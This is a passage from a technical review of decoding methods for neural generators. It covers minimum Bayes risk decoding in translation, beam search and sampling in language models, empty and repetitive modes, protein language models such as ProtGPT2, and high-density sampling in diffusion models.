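But MBR too would choose the empty string if its probability were above about 46%, with the rest shared equally among A, B and C. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes MBR as finding the centre of the model's own distribution. It can reject an odd output, but it can't correct a bias that most of the outputs share. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, note that MBR relies on the model being a good substitute for the true distribution of translations. They pooled samples from several versions of a model with different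 weights, which improved the outputs and reduced fabricated content. Pooling worked better when the versions disagreed more.

### How much MBR gained

In the METEOR comparison, MBR was much better than an average sample in every case. It beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala but not for German. On the test sets, the gains for these two low-data languages occurred only when translating out of English, although Eikema and Aziz describe them as consistent. MBR scored 16.6 against beam search's 17.2 from Nepali into English, and 17.7 against 18.4 from Sinhala into English.

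Beam search did better on these test sets when the models were trained with label smoothing. It averaged 25.9 for Nepali and Sinhala, nearly the same as MBR's 26.0. A team that only wanted better translations could have gotten most of the improvement by training with label smoothing and keeping beam search.

The evaluation also favored MBR over beam search, because MBR chose translations by their METEOR similarity to other samples and the results were then scored with METEOR. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tried several similarity measures and found that they could raise the score on any of their evaluation metrics by choosing translations with a closely related measure. On text similar to the training data, their MBR translations approached the quality of beam search without surpassing it.

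A better-supported advantage of MBR is that it doesn't get worse with more search. In their 2021 follow-up, Eikema and Aziz increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. They chose translations using the metric BEER and scored them with both BEER and BLEU. Both scores rose steadily, at similar rates. Müller and Sennrich also found steady gains up to 100 samples. MBR is unlikely to choose an extra bad sample, because it resembles few of the other candidates, whereas a bad translation found by a wide beam can become the output.

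However, the computation required rises quickly with the number of samples. Comparing 405 samples with one another takes 405², or 164,025, similarity calculations for each sentence. Eikema and Aziz found it more efficient to compare 1,005 candidates with 100 samples, which takes 100,500 calculations and gave higher BEER scores in all three language pairs. The candidates can also come from nucleus sampling or beam search, which can supply good ones with less computation, as long as ancestral samples are used to estimate their value.

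### Biases from the similarity measure

MBR can also inherit biases from the measure it uses to compare translations. Müller and Sennrich tested this with chrF, which counts the character sequences that two texts share. One version of chrF gives more weight to recall, meaning how much of the reference the translation covers. Another gives more weight to precision, meaning how much of the translation appears in the reference. The choice changed the average number of tokens in a translation:

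| Output | German to French | Azerbaijani to English |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| Random samples | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Beam search, no length adjustment | 19.1 | 13.6 |
| MBR, chrF favouring recall | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| MBR, chrF favouring precision | 18.0 | 13.0 |

All the MBR translations came from pools of samples with nearly the right average length, but with the precision-weighted measure they were still shorter than those of beam search. Balancing the two directions of comparison still left the translations shorter than the references. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives each direction its own adjustable weight. Its tests on 12 translation datasets suggest that the best weights depend much more on the metric than on the languages.

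Beam search also overuses common words, and MBR does so to a lesser degree. A rare word appears in few samples, so a translation that contains it has less in common with the other samples. Müller and Sennrich conclude that there is a trade-off, since random samples have the most faithful word frequencies but are the worst translations.

MBR protects well against odd outputs. When Müller and Sennrich trained models on data in which about 10% of the examples were copies of the source sentence, roughly half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs. MBR also produced fewer hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) when a model trained on medical text translated other kinds of text. It beat beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains.

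### Beam search and sampling in large language models

All of these results come from models built only for translation. Large language models can also translate, but chat systems normally sample their outputs, which raises the question of whether translation should still use beam search. Aboulalaâ considers beam search poor for open-ended text but excellent for translation, because the source sentence largely determines the output. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) also uses beam search, citing evidence that it works best for translation with recent language models.

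Early language models did not always translate well with beam search. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) compared it with greedy decoding on LLaMA, an open model from Meta. Beam search was better for translation into English. When translating from English, LLaMA often answered in the wrong language, usually English, and beam search made this more common. Choosing among several outputs, by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding or with a separate quality score, largely solved the problem. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, did better with beam search in both directions.

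Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Decoder-only*, compared a beam of 5 with sampling on TowerInstruct-7B, a language model adapted for translation. They scored the results with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Beam search averaged 83.2 and sampling 81.2, but beam search was slower, at 114 tokens per second against 167. Most of the difference came from translation into Czech, where the scores were 78.9 and 69.0. Across the other six directions, beam search led by about 0.9 points on average. (They tested two other models as well, but some of those figures look like copying errors. One model has identical scores for both methods in four of its seven directions.)

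This comparison supports beam search over a single sample, as Eikema and Aziz had also found, but it doesn't test the value of many samples. Luo and colleagues also set a temperature of 0.7 and cut off improbable tokens instead of using ancestral sampling. These adjustments normally improve individual outputs, so the gap would probably have been larger with ancestral samples.

### When the same metric selects and scores

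Most recent MBR systems compare translations using a learned metric such as COMET, which makes the old METEOR problem more serious. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). They translated English into Chinese with Tower-v2-7B, gave MBR 20 candidates per sentence, and scored the results with several metrics. BLEURT in the table is another learned metric.

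| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| MBR choosing by COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| MBR choosing by BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

Choosing translations by COMET improved their COMET scores but worsened their scores on the other two metrics. Pombal and colleagues found that the usual precaution of choosing with one learned metric and evaluating with another is not enough, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data and so tend to share biases. Comparisons with human ratings showed the same distortion.

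The improvement may be real. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which human judges preferred translations chosen by MBR or similar methods to greedy ones. But their own results show that the metric used to select translations doesn't reliably measure the size of the gain. They propose using the scores from many other metrics to predict what that metric's score would have been without interference.

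*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports interference with all five metrics used for selection. With a small English–German model, choosing translations by COMET raised COMET from 75.1 to 83.1 while BLEU fell from 23.2 to 22.7. BLEURT rose by 3.3 points, which suggests either some real improvement or a preference that the two learned metrics share.

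They try to reduce the effect by cleaning up the table of similarities between candidates and pseudo-references, a much larger version of the one in the train example. A technique called singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns. They keep the strongest patterns, which should reflect agreement among the translations, and discard the rest as noise. This improved scores on other metrics when they chose translations with a learned metric, but worked less well when they chose with metrics that count matching words or characters. It also seems unlikely to remove a preference that affects nearly every comparison, such as one for longer translations, because that would be among the strongest patterns.

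### Present use of many candidates

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, report that nearly all the top systems in recent rounds of WMT, the main translation competition, chose among many candidates, either when translating or when preparing training data. Besides MBR, a common method is quality estimation, in which a learned metric scores each candidate once, against the source sentence alone rather than against pseudo-references.

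With large language models, generating the candidates can take more computation than comparing them. Chen and colleagues therefore generate eight at a time and stop when the best score stabilizes. Compared with always generating 512 candidates, this made MBR 1.5 to 2.7 times faster and quality estimation 3.4 to 4.1 times faster, with little change in most quality scores.

Their results also show something like the beam search curse. With Hy-MT2, a translation model, they compared their most aggressive early stopping with the full 512 candidates. The full search raised the quality estimator's own score from 0.829 to 0.837. But a version of chrF fell from 48.8 to 47.7, and the score from a language model that looks for translation errors worsened from −2.0 to −2.4, where zero is best. The chrF score fell for all three models they tested, and the error score worsened for two. With more candidates,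 quality estimation is more likely to pick a translation that the metric overrates, much as a wide beam is more likely to find one that the translation model overrates. MBR showed no such decline, presumably because a candidate must also resemble the other samples.

The number of candidates worth generating varies from sentence to sentence. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 translations per sentence with four language models. With one model, TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their total improvement within 128 candidates, while many others were still improving.

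Garcia Gilabert and colleagues also found that the best predictor of how much a sentence would improve was the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during greedy decoding, which measures how unsure the model was at each step. Its rank correlation with the total improvement was between 0.57 and 0.69 for MBR. However, they acknowledge that they used COMET both to choose and to score those translations. When they used a different metric to choose, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.43. Even the lower figures suggest that when a model is confident at every step, one output is usually about as good as the best of a thousand.

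## Language models whose most probable text is empty or repetitive

Search does even worse with stories than with translations, as we would expect if having many acceptable outputs makes the most probable one bad. A translation has to match its source sentence, but a story can continue in almost any direction. When a language model continues a text, beam search often repeats the same phrase over and over, and the most probable output, found by exact search, is often empty.

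### Loops in GPT-2

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. One of their prompts was the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a beam width of 32 produced a mention of a scientific study, then the name of a Mexican university over and over. With a width of 64 or more, the output ended right after the prompt. Ancestral sampling produced an incoherent story about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

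They then generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents and compared them with the human-written originals. Perplexity, in the table below, is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of a text's tokens, so predictable text has a low perplexity. A passage counts as ending in a loop if it ends with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

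| Text | Perplexity | Average token probability | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 67% | 73.7% |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 1.5 | 68% | 28.9% |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.7 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Top-k sampling, 40 tokens | 6.9 | 15% | 0.8% |
| Top-k sampling, 640 tokens | 13.8 | 7% | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.1 | 8% | 0.4% |

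Beam search looks better than greedy decoding in the last column, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to its shorter outputs. Loops also reinforce themselves, because each time a phrase occurs, the model gives it a higher probability of occurring again. They found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones.

The text from beam search was far more probable under the model than human text, so the search had not missed good text with an even higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep moving to less predictable words. The researchers doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

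But human text should be less probable than the mode even under a perfect model, so the gap in probability doesn't need that explanation. As with the biased coin, typical outputs are less probable than the mode in almost any distribution over long sequences.

The result for ancestral sampling is stronger evidence of a fault in GPT-2. If the model matched human writing perfectly, its samples would have the same average perplexity as human text, but their average perplexity was nearly twice as high. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the long tail of implausible tokens, and they proposed nucleus sampling to exclude it.

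Top-k sampling also removes low-probability tokens, but it keeps the same number of tokens at every step. After "The capital of France is", only a few tokens make sense, while after "She bought a", hundreds do. A small k removes good tokens in the second case, and a large k lets in bad ones in the first. Nucleus sampling varies the number of tokens it keeps, usually between one and a thousand. On a score that combines human judgments with diversity, where higher is better, nucleus sampling reached 0.97 and ancestral sampling 0.67. Top-k sampling with a well-chosen k of 640 did almost as well as nucleus sampling, at 0.94.

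### Quality rises with likelihood, then falls

Holtzman and colleagues compared decoding methods but did not show how quality changes between the least and most probable texts. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They had GPT-2 continue 20-word prompts by 30 tokens, chose 100 continuations across a wide range of probabilities, and asked crowdworkers to rate them from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

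Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. They call this the likelihood trap. Three continuations of a prompt about a company's phone menu illustrate the range:

| Log-probability | Average token probability | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| −229 | 0.05% | Nonsense |
| −86 | 6% | Reasonable |
| −23 | 46% | Copies the prompt |

The turning point corresponds to an average token probability of about 14%. According to Zhang and colleagues, texts beyond it held less than 0.5% of the probability, so a reader of a hundred random samples would probably see none. But for some prompts, nearly half of the samples were beyond the turning point, presumably because the text was easy to predict and its high probability didn't indicate poor quality.

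The exact position of the peak is also uncertain, because each point on the curve averages only five texts and raters often disagreed. In a separate check of which of two texts was better, agreement between raters was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the curve to produce better text. Their method favored samples with a high total probability but rejected any beyond the turning point. It did worse than temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. They then compared texts with equal total probabilities, and raters preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to ancestral samples. So total probability doesn't fully predict a text's quality, even below the turning point. One very odd word in an otherwise predictable text can give the same total as a series of mildly surprising words, but readers will notice the odd word.

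### Why stories loop and translations don't

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compares decoding methods on several tasks. In story generation with two sizes of GPT-2, between 88% and 99% of the outputs from greedy decoding and beam search ended in loops, against at most 0.23% of ancestral samples. In every other task, less than 1% of outputs ended in loops. Human raters nearly always placed the best story from a search method below the worst one from a sampling-based method. In summarization the order reversed, with beam search averaging 5.2 on an eight-point scale and ancestral sampling 1.8. Raters also liked the beam search summaries better than the human-written ones.

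These tasks used different models and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having many acceptable outputs. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, isolated it better by cutting each source sentence in German–English and Chinese–English translation data to a fixed percentage of its length, leaving the English side whole. A model given only the first 10% of a sentence has to predict the rest, so many more outputs are acceptable. Riley and Chiang trained models of the same design at each percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

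The less of the source the model received, the more repetitive its search outputs became. Their lengths also got worse, with greedy decoding running far too long and wider beams stopping far too early. But the 1,000 samples drawn for each test sentence were no more repetitive than human text, and their lengths were almost right no matter how much of the source was removed. As in translation, the faults were in the mode and the outputs near it.

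Greedy decoding can run forever on a model whose most probable output is very short. Riley and Chiang point out that this happens with even the crudest language model. Suppose a model ignores context and always gives "the" a probability of 0.06, the end token 0.04 and every other word less. Greedy decoding writes "the the the" forever, because "the" is always the most probable next token. But the most probable text is the empty one, with a probability of 0.04, because any longer text also needs an end token and each added word multiplies its probability by 0.06 or less.

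Real loops trap search in a similar way. *Making the Most of your Model* explains that each repetition makes another more likely and the end token less likely. A method that chooses one token at a time therefore stays in the loop, even though the complete text, including its ending, is improbable. GPT-2's loops show its most probable next tokens, and a test that stops at 200 tokens leaves out the low probability of the ending.

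Training data also contribute to looping. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that repetition in the output correlates strongly with repetition in the training text. Looping fell substantially when they randomly hid repeated words from the model's attention during training. They argue that several earlier remedies also worked by penalizing repetition in the training data. Models newer than GPT-2 still loop. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small language models that transcribe documents, discusses outputs that repeat a token or phrase indefinitely and concludes that decoding is not the only cause. Transcription normally has very few acceptable outputs, so ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain these loops.

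### A perfect model with a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a model could learn its training distribution perfectly and still have a bad mode, because a few bad outputs in the training data may be enough to cause one. Many researchers had taken bad modes as evidence that models had learned badly.

Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally probable, and M bad ones, also equally probable. A fraction ε of the training examples contain a bad output. A perfect model then gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output a probability of ε/M. The mode is bad when

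ε/M > (1 − ε)/N

Multiplying both sides by N × M gives εN > M − εM. Moving the terms with ε to one side gives ε(N + M) > M, so the mode is bad when

ε > M/(N + M)

Suppose a three-word sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones. The mode stays good as long as less than 10/30, or a third, of the data is bad. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, there might be 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs and still 10 bad ones, which lowers the limit to 10/(2¹⁰⁰ + 10), or about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is about 10¹⁷ times more probable than any particular good one, but only about one in a trillion samples from the model would be bad.

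Yoshida and colleagues call such bad outputs low-entropy distractors. Together they have a low probability, but there are so few of them that each one is relatively probable. An empty output or a copy of the input is an extreme case, since there is only one of each.

Sampling fails with the opposite kind of noise, as with the noisy television picture described earlier. If every word in a set of equally probable good stories, each 100 words long, is independently misspelled with a probability of 1/10, a perfect model's samples contain ten misspellings on average. The chance that a sample has none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode, however, has no misspellings, because each word is correct with a probability of 0.9 and its misspellings share the remaining 0.1, so correcting any misspelling makes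 the text at least nine times more probable.

The calculation for abstracts assumes that all good outputs are equally probable, which gives the mode the lowest probability it can have at a given entropy. If some good outputs are more probable than others, a bad output needs a higher probability to become the mode. If the good abstracts were distributed like 100 flips of the biased coin, the noise limit would be about 6.5 × 10⁻²², some 80 million times higher. Every real dataset contains more noise than that, so the conclusion still holds for long outputs.

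This noise may or may not explain the bad modes of actual models. *Making the Most of your Model* found it in Europarl, a widely used collection of translated parliamentary debates, where about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs have a German text but an empty English one. At that rate, the empty translation would be the most probable one for any sentence with more than about 256 equally probable good translations. Eight independent choices between two wordings are enough to produce 256 translations.

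If developers filter empty translations out of the training data, a model that still gives them any probability has made an error. The thesis argues that this error would be understandable, because filtered data still contain translations that break off after one word, such as "And" for a whole German clause, and a model could reasonably generalize from those to stopping immediately. The thesis accepts that its own story model, trained on clean data, gives empty endings too much probability. A bad mode does not prove that a model is bad, but in practice some bad modes do come from model error.

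Riley and Chiang's results are a possible objection to the noise argument. They used label smoothing to make their models' distributions much more spread out, and found essentially no change in repetition or length under beam search, so spread alone can't be the cause. But the noise argument depends on how many good outputs there are, and label smoothing creates no new ones, so this experiment doesn't test the argument directly. Their widest beam was also only 20, too narrow to find many true modes.

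### Exact modes of language models

Yoshida and colleagues then looked for the most probable outputs themselves, using the depth-first search that Stahlberg and Byrne had applied to translation, modified to use less memory. They searched a small GPT-2 model trained to add a fifth sentence to four-sentence stories, and three models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA and two versions of it trained to respond to users, Alpaca and Guanaco. They gave the three larger models the same 1,000 instructions.

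| Model | Empty modes | Typical probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | 1 in 2,000 to 2,500 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 8,800 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

For most instructions, LLaMA's most probable response was empty, yet a tester who drew 1,000 samples for a typical instruction would probably never see an empty one. This result is hard to interpret as a fault, because LLaMA was trained on general web text rather than on instructions with answers, and a web text that looks like an instruction may well end there. That explanation does not apply to Alpaca and Guanaco, whose training examples nearly always included a full response.

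The models' empty modes mostly occurred where many answers were possible. When asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, Alpaca had a 151-token mode that followed the preamble. When asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its mode was empty, although a good answer could have been much shorter than 151 tokens. Whether the mode is empty evidently depends more on the number of acceptable answers than on their length.

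The modes that contained text were often good, but some had other faults. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder tag that means there was no output. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that this tag appears in 28 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples (about 0.05%), yet it was the mode for 4.6% of the instructions. This is the most direct evidence for the noise argument because the source of the bad output is known and easy to count.

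Among ten randomly selected non-empty modes from each model, two of Guanaco's only repeated a phrase from the instruction, and four of LLaMA's repeated all or part of the instruction. When the thesis blocked empty outputs from LLaMA, 17.2% of the new modes were a stray piece of LaTeX, a typesetting language, that closes a block of code.

### Good modes of a fixed length

With the smaller models, removing the empty output worked much better. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of exactly L tokens, which they call a length-conditional mode. One test story is about Sarah, who gets a telescope from her father and goes out every night to look at the sky. GPT-2's most probable ending was empty. These were its most probable endings at four other lengths:

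| Length in tokens | Log-probability | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Any (the mode) | −7.79 | Empty |
| 6 | −7.97 | Sarah never looked back. |
| 7 | −8.59 | Sarah loved her new telescope. |
| 8 | −9.38 | Now, Sarah is an astronomer. |
| 12 | −8.91 | Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky. |

The seven-token ending matches the human author's exactly. In a random selection of stories, all 30 length-conditional modes (the most probable outputs of a given length) were grammatical, relevant and free of loops. With a Chinese–English translation model, eight of ten source sentences whose most probable translation was empty had a grammatical 12-token mode. These modes left out much of the content because the full translations were about 30 tokens long.

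This is good evidence that the empty output was hiding sensible text. It is weaker evidence about loops, because the search was too slow for outputs longer than 12 tokens, and 12 tokens leave little room to repeat a phrase. Zhang and colleagues found repetition in the most probable 30-token continuations, but these were cut off at that length and didn't have to end properly. Neither experiment shows what the most probable complete text of several hundred tokens would look like.

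### Search guided by a classifier

Fixing the length doesn't help when the mode is a copied instruction or a piece of LaTeX. Scoring texts by average log-probability per token favors endless loops, and forbidding repeated phrases would spoil proofreading, where most of the text should stay the same. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate, from an unfinished output, whether the finished one would be good, and used it to guide beam search.

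The method follows from Bayes' rule. If g means that the finished output will be good, then

p(next token | text so far, g) = p(next token | text so far) × p(g | text so far and next token) / p(g | text so far)

Beam search multiplies these probabilities over all the tokens. The chance of a good output after one token appears on top of the fraction at that step and on the bottom at the next, so nearly everything cancels. In logarithms, the score of an unfinished output is

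log p(text so far) + log p(g | text so far)

plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The first term is the ordinary beam search score, and the classifier supplies the second.

In the first test, the Chinese–English model had to match the length of the human reference. Guided search with a beam of 5 found the more probable translation in 62.5% of cases, a beam search that simply forced the length did so in 26.4%, and the rest were ties. BLEURT rose from 59.9 to 63.9, while BLEU hardly changed.

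For LLaMA, a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict which responses people will like, labeled outputs as good or bad. On 248 new instructions, human raters preferred the guided output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search output 30.5%. Avoiding empty responses did not account for all of the improvement, because even where ordinary beam search had produced some text, the reward model scored the guided output higher in 59.9% of cases and lower in 19%.

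Guided search beat ordinary beam search, which was already known to work badly on open-ended tasks. Yoshida and colleagues did not compare guided search with the natural alternatives, nucleus sampling and using the reward model to pick the best of several samples. Much of the improvement may also come from the reward model, which captures information about good responses that LLaMA's probabilities do not.

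### Whether modes are worth seeking

Eikema and Aziz argued that a mode with so little probability is essentially arbitrary. *Making the Most of your Model* agrees with them that researchers should judge a model by its samples, but explains bad modes differently. Each good ending to Sarah's story is less probable than the empty one. If low probability made an output arbitrary, these endings should be worse than the mode, but they are better. The mode is bad because a few bad outputs are more probable than any good one, and a search can sometimes exclude those bad outputs.

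Even if a model produced no bad outputs, its mode may not be what a reader wants. The thesis gives a hypothetical example of four-word sentences, such as "Joe eats delicious toast", in which each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with 1% each. The most probable sentence uses all four common words, but it comes up on average only once in 10,000 draws. About two thirds of sentences contain no common word. The standard wording might suit a technical translator, but a novelist would find it dull. Dullness is also the only fault in Sarah's most probable ten-token ending, "Sarah was very happy with her new telescope".

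The case for search is therefore strongest where one standard answer will do and someone can specify which bad outputs to exclude. Search may also work better with models whose distributions are narrower. The thesis describes a July 2023 test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was asked to write a haiku 20 times. Seventeen of the poems contained "whispers" and ten mentioned the moon. When a model concentrates its probability on so few outputs, each one is more likely to have a higher probability than an empty response or a stray tag. Such a model's most probable output could be good simply because the model writes nearly the same poem every time.

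## Protein sequences and images

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A language model can therefore learn proteins much as it learns English. Images are less like language, since brightness and color vary continuously and the usual image models don't choose one token after another. Searching for the most probable output works badly in both cases, giving repetitive proteins and images that are blank, blurry or cartoonish.

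### Search and sampling in ProtGPT2

In *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design*, Ferruz, Schmidt and Höcker (2022) trained the architecture of the large version of GPT-2 from scratch on about 45 million natural protein sequences. The model's tokens are fragments that average about four amino acids. Without a prompt, any protein that could plausibly exist is an acceptable output. *Unexplored regions of the protein sequence-structure* (2023) puts the number of possible chains of 100 amino acids at about 10¹³⁰, so the number of acceptable outputs is enormous even if only a minute fraction of those chains would fold.

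Greedy decoding without a prompt always returns the same protein, and Ferruz and colleagues found that its sequence soon became repetitive. Beam search also produced repetitive sequences. At every beam width from 50 to 100, the amino-acid frequencies matched those of natural proteins less well than with sampling.

To choose the sampling settings, they generated 100 sequences with each candidate setting and compared the frequencies of the seven most common amino acids with those in a million natural proteins. Top-k sampling worked best with k above 800, and they settled on 950 out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Small values of k gave unnatural proteins. GPT-2 had also needed a large k to write well. They kept the temperature at 1, used no nucleus cutoff, and added a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared.

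This evidence is weaker than that from the GPT-2 text experiments. Ferruz and colleagues showed examples of repetitive proteins but didn't count how often search produced them. They also didn't run exact search, so their work doesn't show what ProtGPT2's mode is. None of the settings they list is ancestral sampling, because all of them penalize repetition and choose each token from at most 1,000 candidates. The comparison shows that adjusted samples can look natural when search outputs don't, but it doesn't show how natural samples from the model's own distribution look.

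### Checking proteins by computer

Few people can judge a protein by reading its sequence, so Ferruz and colleagues ran prediction software on 10,000 ProtGPT2 sequences, 10,000 natural ones of similar length, and 10,000 random strings of amino-acid letters. In the table below, a globular protein is one that folds into a compact shape, and helices and sheets are the two main local structures in a folded chain. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.

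| Prediction | Natural | ProtGPT2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globular | 88.4% | 87.6% | Not reported |
| Helix content | 45.2% | 48.6% | Not reported |
| Sheet content | 41.9% | 39.7% | Not reported |
| Average AlphaFold confidence | 75.3 | 63.2 | 44 |
| Sequences with confidence above 70 | 66% | 37% | 7.4% |

The amino-acid frequencies matched too, but that isn't an independent check, because Ferruz and colleagues had chosen the settings to produce the match. The test is also easy to pass, since shuffling a natural protein's amino acids keeps their frequencies the same but usually ruins its ability to fold.

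The structure predictions are more informative. ProtGPT2's sequences look almost natural by the first three measures, but AlphaFold's confidence was high for far fewer of them than for natural sequences. Some of that gap may reflect novelty, since AlphaFold relies partly on related natural sequences and may assign lower confidence to an unfamiliar protein that would fold well. The random strings are also a weak baseline because they include codes for rare or ambiguous amino acids. Shuffled natural proteins would have been harder to beat.

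All of these figures describe a selected group of sequences. Ferruz and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences and discarded every one that reached the 250-token limit before ending, which left 29,876. The results provide little information about the discarded 70%.

They also simulated the physical movement of 12 proteins from each group. Atoms in the ProtGPT2 proteins drifted from their starting positions by an average of 3.12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), close to the 2.93 for natural proteins and far below the 9.41 for random ones. But they had made sure that average AlphaFold confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so the simulation leaves out the difference in confidence that the larger comparison had found.

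None of this shows that a cell could make the proteins, that they would fold as predicted, or that they would do anything useful. In the *Peer Review File*, a reviewer called the evidence insufficient and said that ideally some of the proteins would be made and tested. Ferruz and colleagues responded with the simulations and more structure predictions, but did not add predictions of function, saying that ProtGPT2 had not learned from functional information. Such laboratory tests are possible, and another protein language model, after further training on families of antibacterial enzymes, has produced artificial enzymes about as active as natural ones.

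### Later protein models

Ancestral samples from GPT-2 almost never ended in loops, but protein models have more trouble with repetition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models*, found that randomly generated proteins from ProtGPT2 and a newer model, ESM3, were more repetitive than natural ones. ProtGPT2 tended to repeat short patterns such as AGAGAG, and ESM3 tended to produce long runs of one amino acid. Because this repetition also appears outside the most probable output, a tester can find it by sampling.

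Zhang and colleagues gave each protein a diversity score, which falls with repetition, and a folding score based on AlphaFold's confidence. Higher is better for both. These are their results for ProtGPT2 without a prompt:

| Method | Diversity | Predicted folding |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.728 | 0.621 |
| Changed temperature | 0.756 | 0.612 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.714 | 0.608 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.780 | 0.622 |
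| Steering | 0.824–0.845 | 0.703–0.722 |

They conclude that changes to decoding reduce repetition but worsen folding. Their ProtGPT2 results hardly support this, since the repetition penalty did not lower folding scores and the small drops from the other decoding changes are within the variation between runs. Their own method, steering, did much better. They took repetitive and non-repetitive sequences with similar folding scores, measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups, and added that difference during generation.

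With default settings, giving ProtGPT2 the first tenth of a natural protein also raised diversity to 0.836 and predicted folding to 0.704. The natural beginning may account for some of the increase, but the increase is consistent with the results for translation and stories, where models wrote less repetitively when the input left fewer acceptable outputs.

Developers still sample from protein models. The example code for ProtGPT3, a 2026 successor to ProtGPT2, uses a temperature of 0.8 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9, according to the model-hosting company FriendliAI. FriendliAI also recommends versions with extra training on preferred outputs, which shifts them towards confident structures and away from sequences dominated by a few amino acids. Generated proteins still need experimental validation, according to Hugging Face's *ProtGPT3 10B* page. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental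 fitness with ProteinDPO* uses laboratory measurements of protein stability as the preferences in training.

Search can be useful when the task is narrower. *How to make the most of your masked language model* proposes a randomized form of beam search for improving antibodies. The method scores every sequence that differs from the current one by a single change. In laboratory tests, the sampling method mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Search has fewer ways to go wrong here because it modifies an existing antibody instead of generating a sequence from scratch.

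Generated proteins can look natural individually but still be a poor selection overall. *Unexplored regions of the protein sequence-structure* found that ProtGPT2 and another model, without further training, produced only some of the known protein folds, and in very uneven proportions. Checking sequences one at a time would miss this.

### Steering an image model towards high density

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, they learn to remove random noise from images. To generate an image, they start with pure noise and remove it in many small steps.

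A diffusion model assigns images a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume, whereas a language model assigns each text its own probability. If brightness can take any value, the probability of drawing one exact image is zero. A range of similar images has a positive probability, roughly the density multiplied by the volume of the range. The mode is the image with the highest density.

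Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for images of very high density. An ordinary sampler changes a noisy image x at each step by

dx = [f(t)x − g²(t) ∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dW

Here t is the noise level, and f and g are fixed schedules. The score, ∇log p_t(x), points in the direction in which the density of the noisy image rises fastest. Generation runs from high t to low t, so dt is negative and the score term pushes the image towards higher density. The last term adds fresh noise, which counteracts part of this push.

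Their high-density sampler works as follows:

1. Start with pure noise and sample in the ordinary way until the noise falls to a chosen threshold.
2. From there on, use the same equation without its last term, so that no fresh noise counteracts the push.

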